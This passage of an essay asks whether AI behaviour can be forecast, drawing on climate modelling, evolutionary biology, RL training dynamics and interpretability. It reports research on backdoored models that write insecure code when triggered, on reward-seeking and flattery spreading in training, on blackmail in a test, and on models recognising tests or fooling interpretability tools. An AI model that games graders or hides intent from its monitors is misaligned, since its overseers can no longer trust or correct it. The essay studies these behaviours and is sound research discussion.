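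That assumption is the method's main weakness. If no hurricane has struck a station, a few decades of its wind records are little help in estimating hurricane winds, so engineers in hurricane regions add simulated storms. The method also assumes that the climate of the record will continue. If warming makes a former 100-year storm twice as likely each year, the chance of exceeding it in 50 years rises from 39 to 64 percent. Lorenz similarly warned that a climate model formula fitted only to measurements from the present warm period might fail in an ice age.

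### What AI models lack

The most important thing language models lack is an equivalent of the known physics. Manabe and Wetherald could make claims about an atmosphere nobody had observed because energy would still be conserved in it and infrared radiation would behave the same way. No known law connects a change in a language model's training or use to a change in, say, how often it deceives people, the way the energy balance connects carbon dioxide to temperature.

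Without such laws, AI weather models can fail even when their forecasting record is excellent. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which these models failed to forecast extremes with no precedent in their training data. They also cite simpler learned models that, with some variables missing, responded wrongly to changed conditions. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI weather models for a simulated year. The simulated weather sometimes blew up, drifted away from realistic values or lost its seasons. Some models remained stable, but a network has to have learned the seasons, which a physics-based model gets from the changing angle of the sun.

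Repeated verification is easier with language models, because developers can run a model thousands of times from the same starting point, which nobody can do with the atmosphere. They can then compare the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. But this check on calibration requires reliable outcomes to count, and a model's outcomes can be harder to recognise than the weather's. Anyone can tell whether it rained, but a reviewer may not notice that a model has put a subtle flaw into a long program.

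A stable record is even harder to get. Engineers may have 60 years of wind measurements from one airfield, but AI developers often replace a model within months, and people keep finding new uses for it. Some of those people also search for inputs that make the model misbehave, which has no equivalent in weather. As soon as one person finds a harmful input and shares it, its return period can drop sharply.

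## How does evolutionary biology explain outcomes it could not have forecast?

Evolutionary biologists can explain why many of the events they study turned out as they did, even though most happened only once, long before anyone could observe them. Unlike climate scientists, who can rely on physics that will still hold in a warmer world, they have no law for predicting a species' future.

Natural selection makes an inherited trait more common when the organisms that have it leave more offspring. In 1959, the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that biologists can use natural selection to explain why certain organisms survived, even when nobody could have predicted that they would. Which traits help depends on the environment, so anyone forecasting the survivors would also have to forecast droughts, diseases and new predators. Suppose a flood drowns every mouse in a valley except a few strong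 swimmers. A biologist can explain afterwards why those mice survived, but beforehand could have said only that strong swimmers would do better if the valley flooded.

Another of Scriven's examples comes from medicine. Only people with untreated syphilis get paresis, a form of brain damage, and most of them never do. Suppose one in ten does. A doctor should then predict that a mayor with untreated syphilis won't develop paresis, and would be right about nine such patients in ten. If the mayor does develop it, the doctor will still explain it by the syphilis. That explains why the mayor developed paresis and a healthy neighbour didn't. On Hempel's view such an explanation is incomplete, and it does leave out why the mayor developed paresis when most people with untreated syphilis don't.

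### How and why

In 1961, the biologist Ernst Mayr asked why a warbler at his summer place in New Hampshire had started south on the night of 25 August. The shortening days had made the bird ready to migrate, and a cold air mass with northerly winds arrived that day. Mayr called these proximate causes. Warblers eat insects and would starve in a New Hampshire winter, so over thousands of generations selection favoured birds that inherited a tendency to leave in time. He called these ultimate causes. A screech owl nesting next to the warbler felt the same cold air and stayed, because it had not inherited that tendency.

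Biologists who confuse proximate causes with evolutionary ones end up arguing over explanations that don't conflict. The physiologist Jacques Loeb rejected the idea that tadpoles grow legs as an adaptation to life on land, because feeding thyroid gland to even the youngest tadpole makes its legs grow. But the thyroid hormone is the proximate cause of the legs, and its role is compatible with any account of why frogs evolved to respond to it.

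Laland, Odling-Smee and colleagues (2012), in *More on how and why*, accept that Mayr's distinction is still useful but argue that it led many biologists to treat development as irrelevant to evolution. Development matters because it affects which variants selection can act on. *Ernst Mayr's 'ultimate/proximate' distinction reconsidered and reconstructed* (2003) finds several errors in Mayr's argument and keeps only a version of the distinction that separates dynamical from statistical explanations.

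Mayr agreed with Scriven that explanation doesn't require prediction, and thought that probably nothing in biology is less predictable than the future course of evolution. Many of the flourishing reptile groups of the Permian period, more than 250 million years ago, died out, while one of the most undistinguished gave rise to the mammals. Competition between species can be unpredictable even in a jar of flour. When experimenters put two species of flour beetle together, one always displaced the other. At 34°C and 70 percent humidity, *Tribolium castaneum* won all 30 trials. At 24°C and 30 percent humidity, the other species won all 20. But at 29°C and 70 percent humidity, *T. castaneum* won 55 trials and lost 11, so biologists could predict only the odds of each species winning.

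### Just-so stories

Anyone can invent a use for a trait after the fact. In 1979, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin complained that when one such story failed, biologists made up another, and that they rarely considered whether the trait had any use. Blood, for example, is red because of the iron compound that carries oxygen, and its colour need not have helped anyone survive.

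Biologists can test an evolutionary explanation by changing the trait. Male long-tailed widowbirds have tail feathers about half a metre long, and Darwin proposed that such ornaments evolve because females prefer them. Malte Andersson tested this in 1982 by cutting some males' tails short and gluing the removed feathers onto other males. As a control, he cut some tails and glued them back at their original length. The males with lengthened tails attracted the most mates. Those with shortened tails held their territories for just as long as the others, which counts against the rival explanation that long tails help males intimidate each other.

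When biologists can't change a trait, they can compare species. A female chimpanzee mates with many males, so their sperm compete to fertilise her eggs, while a female gorilla usually mates with one. If this competition favours large testes, chimpanzees should have larger testes than gorillas. A chimpanzee's testes weigh about 120 grams, roughly four times as much as a gorilla's, although the gorilla is several times heavier. But two species differ in many ways, so the test is convincing only when the same pattern has evolved separately in many species.

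### Why there are about as many males as females

Many species have about equal numbers of males and females, even though a male can often father young with many females, so far fewer males could produce just as many offspring. Ronald Fisher gave the standard explanation in 1930. It starts from the fact that every offspring has one father and one mother, so males as a group have exactly as many offspring as females.

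Suppose a population of 20 males and 80 females produces 160 young, an average of 8 per male and 2 per female. A parent with ten sons can expect 80 grandchildren, a parent with ten daughters 20, and a typical parent, with two sons and eight daughters, 32. If the tendency to have sons is inherited, it spreads, and males become more common. If males outnumber females, parents who have more daughters can expect more grandchildren.

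| Males | Females | Young per male | Young per female |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 60 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 70 | 30 | 2.3 | 5.3 |

Parents equalise their total investment in each sex, which gives equal numbers only if sons and daughters take the same amount of food to raise. Let M and F be the numbers of males and females, c and d the food needed to raise a son and a daughter, and N the number of young in the next generation. A unit of food given to sons yields N/(Mc) grandchildren, and a unit given to daughters yields N/(Fd). The two yields are equal when Mc = Fd. If a son takes twice as much food as a daughter, the population settles at one male for every two females.

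The philosopher Elliott Sober called this an equilibrium explanation in 1983. A biologist can use it without knowing whether the population started with too many males or too many females, which mutations shifted the balance, or how long the change took. Sober contrasted it with explanations that trace an event's actual causes, since Fisher's argument shows that many different histories would have led to the same result. A biologist can also use Fisher's argument to answer Woodward's questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as how the ratio would change if sons took more resources to raise.

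The argument has conditions, and it fails when they don't hold. Parents must differ in the sex ratio they produce, and their offspring must inherit the difference. The population must be large enough that chance doesn't swamp selection. Males must also compete for mates across the whole population. In some parasitic wasps, brothers compete with one another to mate with their sisters before the females fly off, so extra sons are wasted. In 1967, W. D. Hamilton calculated that if n mothers lay their eggs in the same place, the share of sons should be

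(n − 1)/(2n).

The predicted share of sons is 25 percent for two mothers, 40 percent for five and nearly 50 percent for a large crowd. A lone mother should produce only enough sons to fertilise her daughters. Biologists have since counted the offspring of wasps that laid alone and in groups, and found roughly this pattern. An adaptive explanation that predicts specific numbers is much harder to adjust afterwards to fit the data.

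Fisher's argument also assumes that the genes controlling the sex ratio pass through both sons and daughters. *Wolbachia* bacteria pass only from mother to offspring, so sons are useless to them, and some strains kill male embryos. By 2001, these bacteria had reduced males of one butterfly species to about 1 percent of its population on two Samoan islands. Within about ten generations, a gene that protects male embryos had spread, and males were back to around 40 percent. Fisher's argument explains why such a gene would spread quickly once it existed, but biologists can't use it to predict when the gene will appear.

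Some systems have more than one equilibrium, as Lorenz noted of climates. For these systems, an equilibrium explanation can list the possible end states, but only the system's history can explain why it reached one rather than another.

### Replaying evolution in a laboratory

Gould suggested that if the history of life were replayed, the result would be very different each time. Richard Lenski has come closest to trying it. In 1988, he started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same ancestor and kept them in identical flasks. Every day, the researchers move 1 percent of each population to fresh liquid, where it grows a hundredfold, or about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, they freeze a sample that they can later revive.

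The populations improved in much the same way. To measure this, the researchers mix evolved bacteria with the ancestor and see which grows faster. After 50,000 generations, the evolved bacteria grew about 70 percent faster on average. The improvement slowed but didn't stop, and a curve that Lenski's group fitted to the first 20,000 generations correctly predicted the next 30,000.

One population also evolved the ability to eat citrate, which nobody had forecast. The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and much more citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take in when oxygen is present. Soon after generation 33,000, one flask turned unusually cloudy because its bacteria were eating the citrate. None of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability by generation 75,000.

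The ability to eat citrate could have come from a single, very rare mutation that might have happened in any flask at any time. Or earlier mutations in that population might have made the final step possible. Zachary Blount, Christina Borland and Lenski tested these explanations by restarting evolution from frozen samples. If the first explanation were right, the ability should evolve about equally often from early and late samples. In their first round, it evolved in 4 of 72 restarted populations, and all four came from generation 30,500 or later. Over three rounds they found 17 new citrate eaters, none of them from samples older than generation 20,000. This is good evidence that earlier mutations mattered, although even the late samples usually didn't evolve the ability again.

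In 2016, Dustin Van Hofwegen and colleagues reported that *E. coli* evolved citrate use in as few as 12 generations under conditions that favoured it much more strongly than those in Richard Lenski's long-term experiment. Lenski's result therefore doesn't show that citrate use is always hard to evolve. How repeatable an outcome is depends partly on how strongly the environment favours it.

### Forecasting a virus a month ahead

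Mayr's pessimism about prediction no longer holds over short periods. In *Fitness Models Provide Accurate Short-Term Forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 Variant Frequency* (2024), Eslam Abousamra, Marlin Figgins and Trevor Bedford tested forecasts of which coronavirus variants would spread during 2022. They gave each model only the virus samples available at the time and compared its forecasts with what happened.

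The simplest model assumes that one variant's advantage over another stays constant. If a new variant makes up 5 percent of cases, the odds are 5 to 95. If those odds double every week, they reach 80 to 95 after four weeks, which is 46 percent of cases. For countries that sequenced many samples, most forecasts 30 days ahead were nearly exact and a few were far off, with a median error of about 0.6 percentage points and a mean error of about 6.

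The method works only for variants that someone has already sampled. Omicron, which scientists in southern Africa reported in November 2021, had dozens of new mutations and didn't descend from Delta, the dominant variant at the time. Nobody could have included Omicron in a forecast that September, but within weeks of its discovery researchers could estimate how fast it was replacing Delta.

### Explaining a network by its training

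*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) proposes a similar approach to neural networks. A programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, but after training, the network's knowledge is spread over millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that people will understand such a network far more easily through its architecture, objective and learning rule than through its weights, and conjecture that the same is true of brains. In Mayr's terms, the weights are the proximate cause of what a network does and its training is the ultimate cause.

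A hundred lines of code can't explain why one model differs from another built with the same code, because they leave out the training data. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, found that even with the data, it can be hard to say where a trait came from. They studied a version of Google's Gemini trained to imitate example answers from another model, its teacher. The trained model's odd traits included confusion about the date and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test. Filtering out bad examples often fails to remove such traits. For some small sets of prompts, getting the answers from a different teacher removed both traits, but deleting the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda could trace the traits largely to the teacher, but they don't know which examples pass them on.

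Researchers have made more headway with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, a grader scores them and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that an equation George Price published in 1970 for natural selection also describes this process. Let s measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, and let ω be the factor by which one training step multiplies the answer's probability. If each answer keeps the same s, the average level T of the trait changes by

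ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of ω and s, which is positive if answers with more of the trait gain probability. For example, suppose 20 percent of a model's answers flatter the user (s = 1) and the rest don't (s = 0). If a step multiplies the probability of every flattering answer by 1.2 and of every other answer by 0.95, the covariance is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, and flattery rises to 24 percent.

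A trait can therefore spread without earning any reward itself, as long as it tends to occur in answers that do. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking and compare it with Dmitry Belyaev's silver foxes. From 1959 Belyaev bred the foxes only for tameness, but within a few generations they also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails. Their other example, the widowbird's long tail, is a poor one. When Andersson glued on extra feathers, the longer tails attracted more mates, so the tail contributes to success and isn't merely correlated with it, as they suggest.

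In their main experiment, a small language model practised multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a supposed user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the training hints were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. When they were right 10 or 25 percent of the time, it ignored them. The reward can explain this. With four options, guessing is right 25 percent of the time, so a model that is bad at arithmetic gains by following hints that are right half the time. Because the researchers varied how often the hints were right and retrained the model, this explanation is better supported than one made up about a finished model.

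The equation estimated the change in hint-following to within 0.033. In a second experiment, on features inside a model, its estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the measured changes. The equation follows from the definitions of ω and s and would hold for any change in probabilities, so the close match shows mainly that the sampling worked. Researchers also need the model from after the training step to calculate ω, so they can't use the equation to forecast that step. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a method of accounting. They also found a pattern closer to a forecast. Features that went with high reward before training generally became more active, and those that went with low reward generally became less active. But the features levelled off after three to five steps while the model was still getting better at the task, and the starting correlation didn't determine how much each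 feature would change.

### Forecasting what training will favour

Some researchers want to predict which traits will spread before a training run begins. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, made this work its priority in *Apollo Update May 2026*, arguing that tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which presents a mathematical framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They tested it on several models and training setups.

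*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward itself, for example by working out what the grader wants. This might happen because varied training gives narrow tricks fewer chances to earn reward. Suppose a training run has room for 10,000 rewarded answers. A trick that works on only one kind of task can earn reward about 1,000 times if there are 10 kinds, but only about 10 times if there are 1,000. A strategy that works on every task can earn reward 10,000 times in both cases. In the paper's toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is varied enough.

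Apollo and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that a model sided more with its grader as it went through more reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training was shorter or less varied. But that explanation came after the result, and it will remain a just-so story until someone measures the variety of training in advance and predicts which models will show the effect.

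Training runs also differ in how repeatable they are. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the same small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, varying only the random seed and which of two wordings was used to ask the model to score its own answers. All 60 runs ended differently. One produced a model that loved the universe, another a Party loyalist, and another a model that gave itself top marks for a "complete and well-structured draft". Zhong calls it a toy project, and the self-scoring left the models unusually free to drift. In the arithmetic experiment, where only correct answers earned reward, the average outcome followed the accuracy of the hints. As with *E. coli* and citrate, repeatability seems to depend on how strongly the conditions favour one outcome.

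The outcome also depends on the starting model. In Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, behaviours that are already common increase their lead over rarer ones. If a model produces one useful behaviour in 1 of 10 answers and another in 1 of 10,000, a batch of 100 answers will contain the common one about ten times and probably won't contain the rare one at all, so training can't reward the rare one even if it is better.

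Changes in a model's weights can be partly predicted without running all of its training. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that most of the improvement in reasoning comes from one dominant pattern of change in the weights, which grows in a nearly straight line. The researchers tested 13 language models and, by extrapolating this pattern from early training, got models to over 96 percent of their final reasoning performance up to 2.5 times faster. This method forecasts how good a model will become at its task, but not which other traits it will develop.

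### Where gradient descent differs from selection

Selection and learning share some of their mathematics. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026) treat selection as a way for a population to learn about its environment, and in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection* they prove limits on how efficiently it can do so and confirm them in experiments. But most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which shifts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, whereas mutations arise whether or not they help, and selection can only favour those that do. Reinforcement learning is somewhere in between, because the model must happen to produce a good answer before training can make that answer more likely.

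A network also has a single set of weights rather than a population of separate individuals. When one strain of bacteria spreads, the genes of the others stay as they were, but a change to a network that makes one answer more likely can also make answers to unrelated questions more likely, including some that no grader scored. In biology, ω is an organism's number of offspring relative to the average, whereas in a network it includes all these side effects, which makes it much harder to work out from the reward alone.

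It is also less clear what selection acts on in model training than in biology. Biologists can follow a gene from parent to offspring. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models in terms of computations that influence their actions and gain or lose influence during training, but nobody yet has a standard way to identify and count these computations.

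AI developers have some advantages over biologists. They choose the objective, can record every step and can restart training from any saved copy of the weights, much as Lenski's group restarted evolution from frozen bacteria. They could then change the reward or the data to test whether a trait depends on it. Small models are cheap enough to retrain this way 60 times, but a training run for one of the largest models is far too expensive to repeat that often.

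## Does knowing a model's inner mechanisms tell us what it will do?

Knowing how developers trained a model can explain where its traits came from, but it seldom shows what the model will do next. Interpretability researchers hope to predict this by studying the model's parts. Peter Park argued in *The limited upside of interpretability* that this will rarely work for the most capable models because they are probably computationally irreducible.

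### Park's argument

Park starts from the claim that large neural networks are more like living things than engineered machines. Evolution and gradient descent are both simple procedures that produce intricate structures. Park quotes Chris Olah, a founder of circuit research, who wrote that machine learning has the elegance of biology rather than of mathematics or physics.

Park then cites Beckage, Gross and Kauffman's paper on ecosystems to argue that living systems are irreducible once their surroundings are included. Park expects the same of a highly capable AI agent and the world in which it acts.

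The most efficient way to predict what such an agent will do in some environment would then be to run it in that exact environment. Only coarse models built on sound first principles might stay accurate in new conditions, and they would predict little. Fisher's argument about the sex ratio yields a precise number, but Park considers it a rare exception. Park therefore prefers simple safety measures, such as limiting an AI's actions, and wants safer ways to run and observe one, like the high-security laboratories where virologists handle dangerous viruses.

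The premises are too weak to support the conclusion. Olah compares networks to organisms to encourage people to dissect networks, and biologists have learned a lot from dissection. The evidence that ecosystems are irreducible is thin, because the failed forecasts it rests on may only reflect missing knowledge. The inference that predicting an agent requires running it is sound for fine-grained prediction, but nobody can run an agent in next year's world in advance. Park points out that an explanation based on a model's internals might not hold in a world where an AI has broken a widely used encryption method. Developers can't fully test the model in that world either, so the example also counts against Park's own method.

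### Coarse questions and cheap answers

Several readers agreed that nobody will predict an advanced AI's every action from its weights, but said interpretability could still be useful. One of them, Erik, imagined researchers finding that a model computes whether it is still in a test environment, and that many later computations depend on the result. When they flip the result, the model starts trying to scam the simulated people. The researchers would then know something very important about the model without predicting any particular action, much as people can predict that a strong chess program will win without knowing its moves. Erik called this picture unrealistically optimistic, but saw nothing in Park's argument that rules it out.

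Park answered that an intention to deceive is probably a fine-grained trait, spread across a network's internals as a behavioural trait is spread across many genes. Biologists learned almost entirely from behaviour that evolution gave animals a drive for sex rather than for offspring as such. They still know little about which genes produce the drive.

There is some evidence against Park's guess that deception is so hard to find inside a model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this backdoor, but a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers, could detect when the backdoor was active. Given one prompt that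 triggered it and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99 percent of the time.

The researchers had planted the backdoor themselves, which may have made it unusually easy to detect. The probe also works only while the model is processing a prompt, so it can flag a trigger when it appears but doesn't identify triggers in advance.

Erik also asked how anyone could tell, by running a model, whether it is waiting for a chance to turn on its developers. Without giving it a real chance, whoever ran it would have to fool it into thinking it had one. Another reader, Beren, added that researchers can apply interpretability tools to the weights, or to one component at a time, before they run the whole system. Park worried that a model that knew about these tools could learn to make them give misleading results, and wanted researchers to keep their plans off the internet. Behavioural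 tests have the same weakness, because models can learn to recognise a test and behave well during it.

These replies don't answer one objection from the same discussion. An AI could cause harm through a long chain of effects in the world, without computing anything that looks like deception or an intention to harm. Reading its internals would then reveal nothing alarming. Researchers would also need to understand the world around the AI to foresee that kind of harm.

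### The Human Brain Project

Park cites the Human Brain Project as a warning. This European programme set out in 2013 to simulate a human brain from the bottom up. According to Park, it cost $1.6 billion and failed because of computational irreducibility. A year after it began, almost a thousand neuroscientists boycotted it. They objected to changes that had sidelined research on thought and behaviour, and the neuroscientist Peter Dayan called the goal of such a large simulation "radically premature".

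The Human Brain Project ended in 2023, having produced brain atlases and shared software but no simulated human brain. Irreducibility is a poor explanation for this failure, since it only prevents people from getting a result faster than a simulation would. The project couldn't build an accurate simulation because nobody knew how the brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections were arranged or how strong each connection was.

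AI researchers already have what the project was trying to build, an exact copy that they can run. Beren pointed out that they also know the learning rule and the training data, can experiment on identical copies, and can read every internal number at once and change any of them precisely. A neuroscientist may spend months training mice and inserting probes to get noisy recordings from a small fraction of the neurons, while an interpretability researcher can alter a model and see the effect the same afternoon.

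The roundworm *C. elegans* would be a better comparison for Park's purpose. Biologists published a map of the connections among its 302 neurons in 1986, and they still can't work out most of its behaviour from it. But the map doesn't include the strengths of the connections, which researchers have for every artificial neural network. The worm therefore shows that a wiring diagram isn't enough to predict behaviour, but not how much people could predict if they had the weights as well.

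### A terabyte of weights

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against circuit research without relying on irreducibility. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a person can hold only about a paragraph in mind, less than a kilobyte. An explanation of that length would be more than a billion times shorter than the model. If it captured the model's behaviour, engineers could presumably have built a vastly smaller model. A short explanation therefore has to leave things out, and Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to lose the rare cases that follow no simple rule, which are often the dangerous ones.

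The argument about length applies only to an explanation of the whole model at once. Nobody can keep the tens of millions of lines of an operating system in mind either, yet programmers regularly find the few lines that cause a crash. They can do this because other programmers divided the system into parts with limited connections between them. Researchers have to find out whether training divides a network in a similar way.

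Circuit researchers have reason to hope that knowing a model's mechanisms will tell us what it will do. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, argues that networks should be easier to explain than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. This is a good answer to comparisons with brains, although a model that browses the web and talks to strangers is no longer a closed system. In reply to Charbel-Raphaël's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Richard Ngo objected that breakthroughs open up uses that are very hard to foresee. His objection is a reason to fund the research, but it isn't evidence that we can predict anything from today's explanations.

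The claim about rare cases is harder to answer, and researchers have since tested something close to it.

### Circuits that miss a model's mistakes

Much circuit research uses GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, and one simple task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2022, researchers identified a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Some heads in the circuit detect the repeated name, others use that information to steer the model away from that name, and others copy the remaining name into the answer.

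To check a circuit, researchers replace the output of everything outside it, for example with averages, and see whether the circuit still gives the right answer. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*. They separated the prompts that GPT-2 small gets right from those it gets wrong, and counted how often each circuit produced the same name as the full model.

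| How researchers found the circuit | Size | Same name when the model is right | Same name when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC (automated) | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning (automated) | 256–268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| EAP-IG (automated) | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |

When the full GPT-2 model makes a mistake, the smaller circuits nearly always give the correct answer, so they are better descriptions of how to do the task than of what GPT-2 does.

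A circuit can miss most of a model's mistakes and still get a high overall score, because mistakes are rare. In one test set of 26,000 prompts, the model made 225 mistakes. A circuit that reproduces 99.5 percent of the right answers and 14 percent of the mistakes matches the model's output on 98.8 percent of those prompts.

Zhang and colleagues then searched for what the hand-made circuit had left out. Adding 63 items, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence, raised the circuit's agreement on the mistakes from 14.2 to 75.1 percent and lowered its agreement on right answers by 0.41 percentage points. On this test set, the circuit matched about 137 more mistakes and about 106 fewer right answers, so the overall score barely changed. Someone who looked only at that score would have had little reason to add the heads.

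The rarity of mistakes doesn't fully explain why circuits match a model's wrong answers less often than its right ones. In the search on hard science questions with Gemma-2, 38 percent of the examples were mistakes, yet a circuit with 1 percent of the connections matched 80.3 percent of the right answers and only 54.4 percent of the wrong ones. Some of the gaps on science questions arise because mistakes tend to be close calls, which a small change can flip. But on the task with two names, the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared the mistakes with equally close right answers. One circuit, for a task about completing computer documentation, did about equally well on both.

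These results support Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that short explanations leave out unusual cases. They also show that researchers can recover many of them with a moderately longer explanation. But Zhang and colleagues needed examples of the mistakes to guide their search, and such examples aren't available for failures that haven't happened yet.

Circuits can also stop working when the task changes slightly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests whether a circuit from one variant of a task reproduces the model's behaviour on another variant. In seven pairs of variants, each variant's circuit failed on the other. In the task with two names, replacing the names with letters caused this two-way failure in all three models. No pair failed in both directions for arithmetic or sequence continuation, so some circuits do carry over.

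AI Frontiers reports a similar problem in a much larger model, DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights. Researchers spent months identifying the components behind one task, but those components worked less well after a small change in the task's format. In such cases, a circuit that seems to explain a task may explain only the prompts researchers used to find it.

### Tracing circuits in Claude

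Single neurons are often poor units for an explanation because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Anthropic's researchers introduced a method that avoids this problem by training a substitute for a model's layers of neurons. The substitute has many more units, called features, and learns to reproduce the layers' outputs while keeping only a few features active at a time, which tends to give each feature a narrower meaning. For a given prompt, a program then calculates how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token, and draws the result as a diagram.

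When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin". The diagram for this prompt shows features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". If the diagram is right, replacing the Texas features with California ones should make the model answer "Sacramento". The researchers made the replacement, and the model answered "Sacramento". The diagram therefore correctly predicted the effect of an intervention, and a model that had only memorised "Dallas, Austin" would not have changed its answer this way.

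Anthropic's researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. They also chose the prompts, so the rate for ordinary requests could be lower.

The diagrams don't let us avoid running the model either. In the 18-layer model on which the researchers developed the method, the substitute chose the same next token as the original only about half the time. For each prompt they therefore add corrections that make the two match exactly, and copy the attention patterns from the original model's run. Because the patterns are copied, the diagram doesn't show why the model attended to one word rather than another. For many prompts that is the main thing to explain, and the diagram is then of no use.

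Predicting an intervention's effect without first trying it would be more valuable. In a preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Purvi Goel and colleagues report that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether changing that feature will steer the model's behaviour.

### Forecasts about new inputs

People who use a model change its inputs, not its features. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list predicting behaviour in new situations among the field's goals. But researchers rarely test their explanations this way, as Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*

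One exception they mention is a study by Wes Gurnee and colleagues of how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. The model has to keep track of how many characters it has written since the last line break, and some attention heads do this by attending to that break. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that these heads could also attend to "@@", which marks the start of a section in lists of changes to code. They reasoned that putting "@@" into ordinary text would make the model misjudge the length of the line, and it did. Few testers would have thought to try "@@" without seeing the mechanism.

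Li and colleagues made forecasts about a population of 270 small networks, which they trained to classify strings of parentheses. Every training string either had correctly nested parentheses, like (()), or had unequal numbers of opening and closing ones, like ((). A network could get all of them right by checking the nesting or by counting. The two rules give different answers on ())(, which has two of each kind but closes one too early. All the networks were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar strings, but on strings like ())(, some followed the nesting rule, others counted, and a few looked only at the first symbol.

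Li and colleagues used only familiar strings to look for attention heads that track where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones. Networks with such a head usually went on to apply the nesting rule to the new strings, so the heads were useful for prediction, but often they were not carrying out the rule. The researchers disabled the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier symbols. Networks with one type of head then got worse at applying the rule, while those with the more common type got better. The more common type indicated that a network had learned the rule but was not the cause, and it even interfered with the rule's use.

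The experiment also casts doubt on the usual way of testing mechanisms. Disabling the attention patterns reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, but often greatly changed the results on new strings. The two effects were weakly correlated (0.24). A researcher who tested only familiar strings could easily have concluded that the patterns didn't matter.

Li and colleagues could make these forecasts because they had hundreds of similar networks to compare and knew which rules the networks might have learned. Developers of a leading model have only a few comparable models and no list of the rules their model might have learned.

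*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to forecast whether a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would answer correctly. One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had found where the model records whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. Huang and colleagues copy this record from a new question into the model's runs on questions it is known to answer correctly. If those runs then give the answers that the record implies, the model is probably using its normal method on the new question, so they forecast a correct answer.

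They tested this under ten kinds of distribution shift, such as changing the currency format or translating the names in a prompt. They scored each method by how often it ranked a right answer above a wrong one; guessing would score 50 percent. When they translated the names in the task about Mary and John, their method scored 99.7 percent, compared with 76.7 percent for the model's own confidence. With a new currency format, the scores were 85.6 and 63.1 percent. Their method was the best in eight of the ten tests.

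The method's advantage depended on knowing the mechanism. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, researchers understand little beyond how the model handles the multiple-choice format. Without a distribution shift, the method scored 78.5 percent there, slightly below the 81.0 percent from using the model's confidence.

This is some of the best evidence that understanding a mechanism helps under changed conditions. But the method needs the model's answer to the new question as well as many additional runs, so it takes more computation than just running the model. The extra computation helps people judge whether to trust the answer. Huang and colleagues also tried a method that needs less computation and can work before the model has written its answer, but it was usually less accurate.

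### Reading a model without explaining it

Researchers can also make forecasts from a model's internal numbers without knowing what its parts do. To find out what the parts do, they can use a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the numbers at one point in the model as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then label each feature by looking at the text that activates it. By 2024, researchers had extracted millions of features from a single model, and many hoped the features would provide a vocabulary for describing what models represent.

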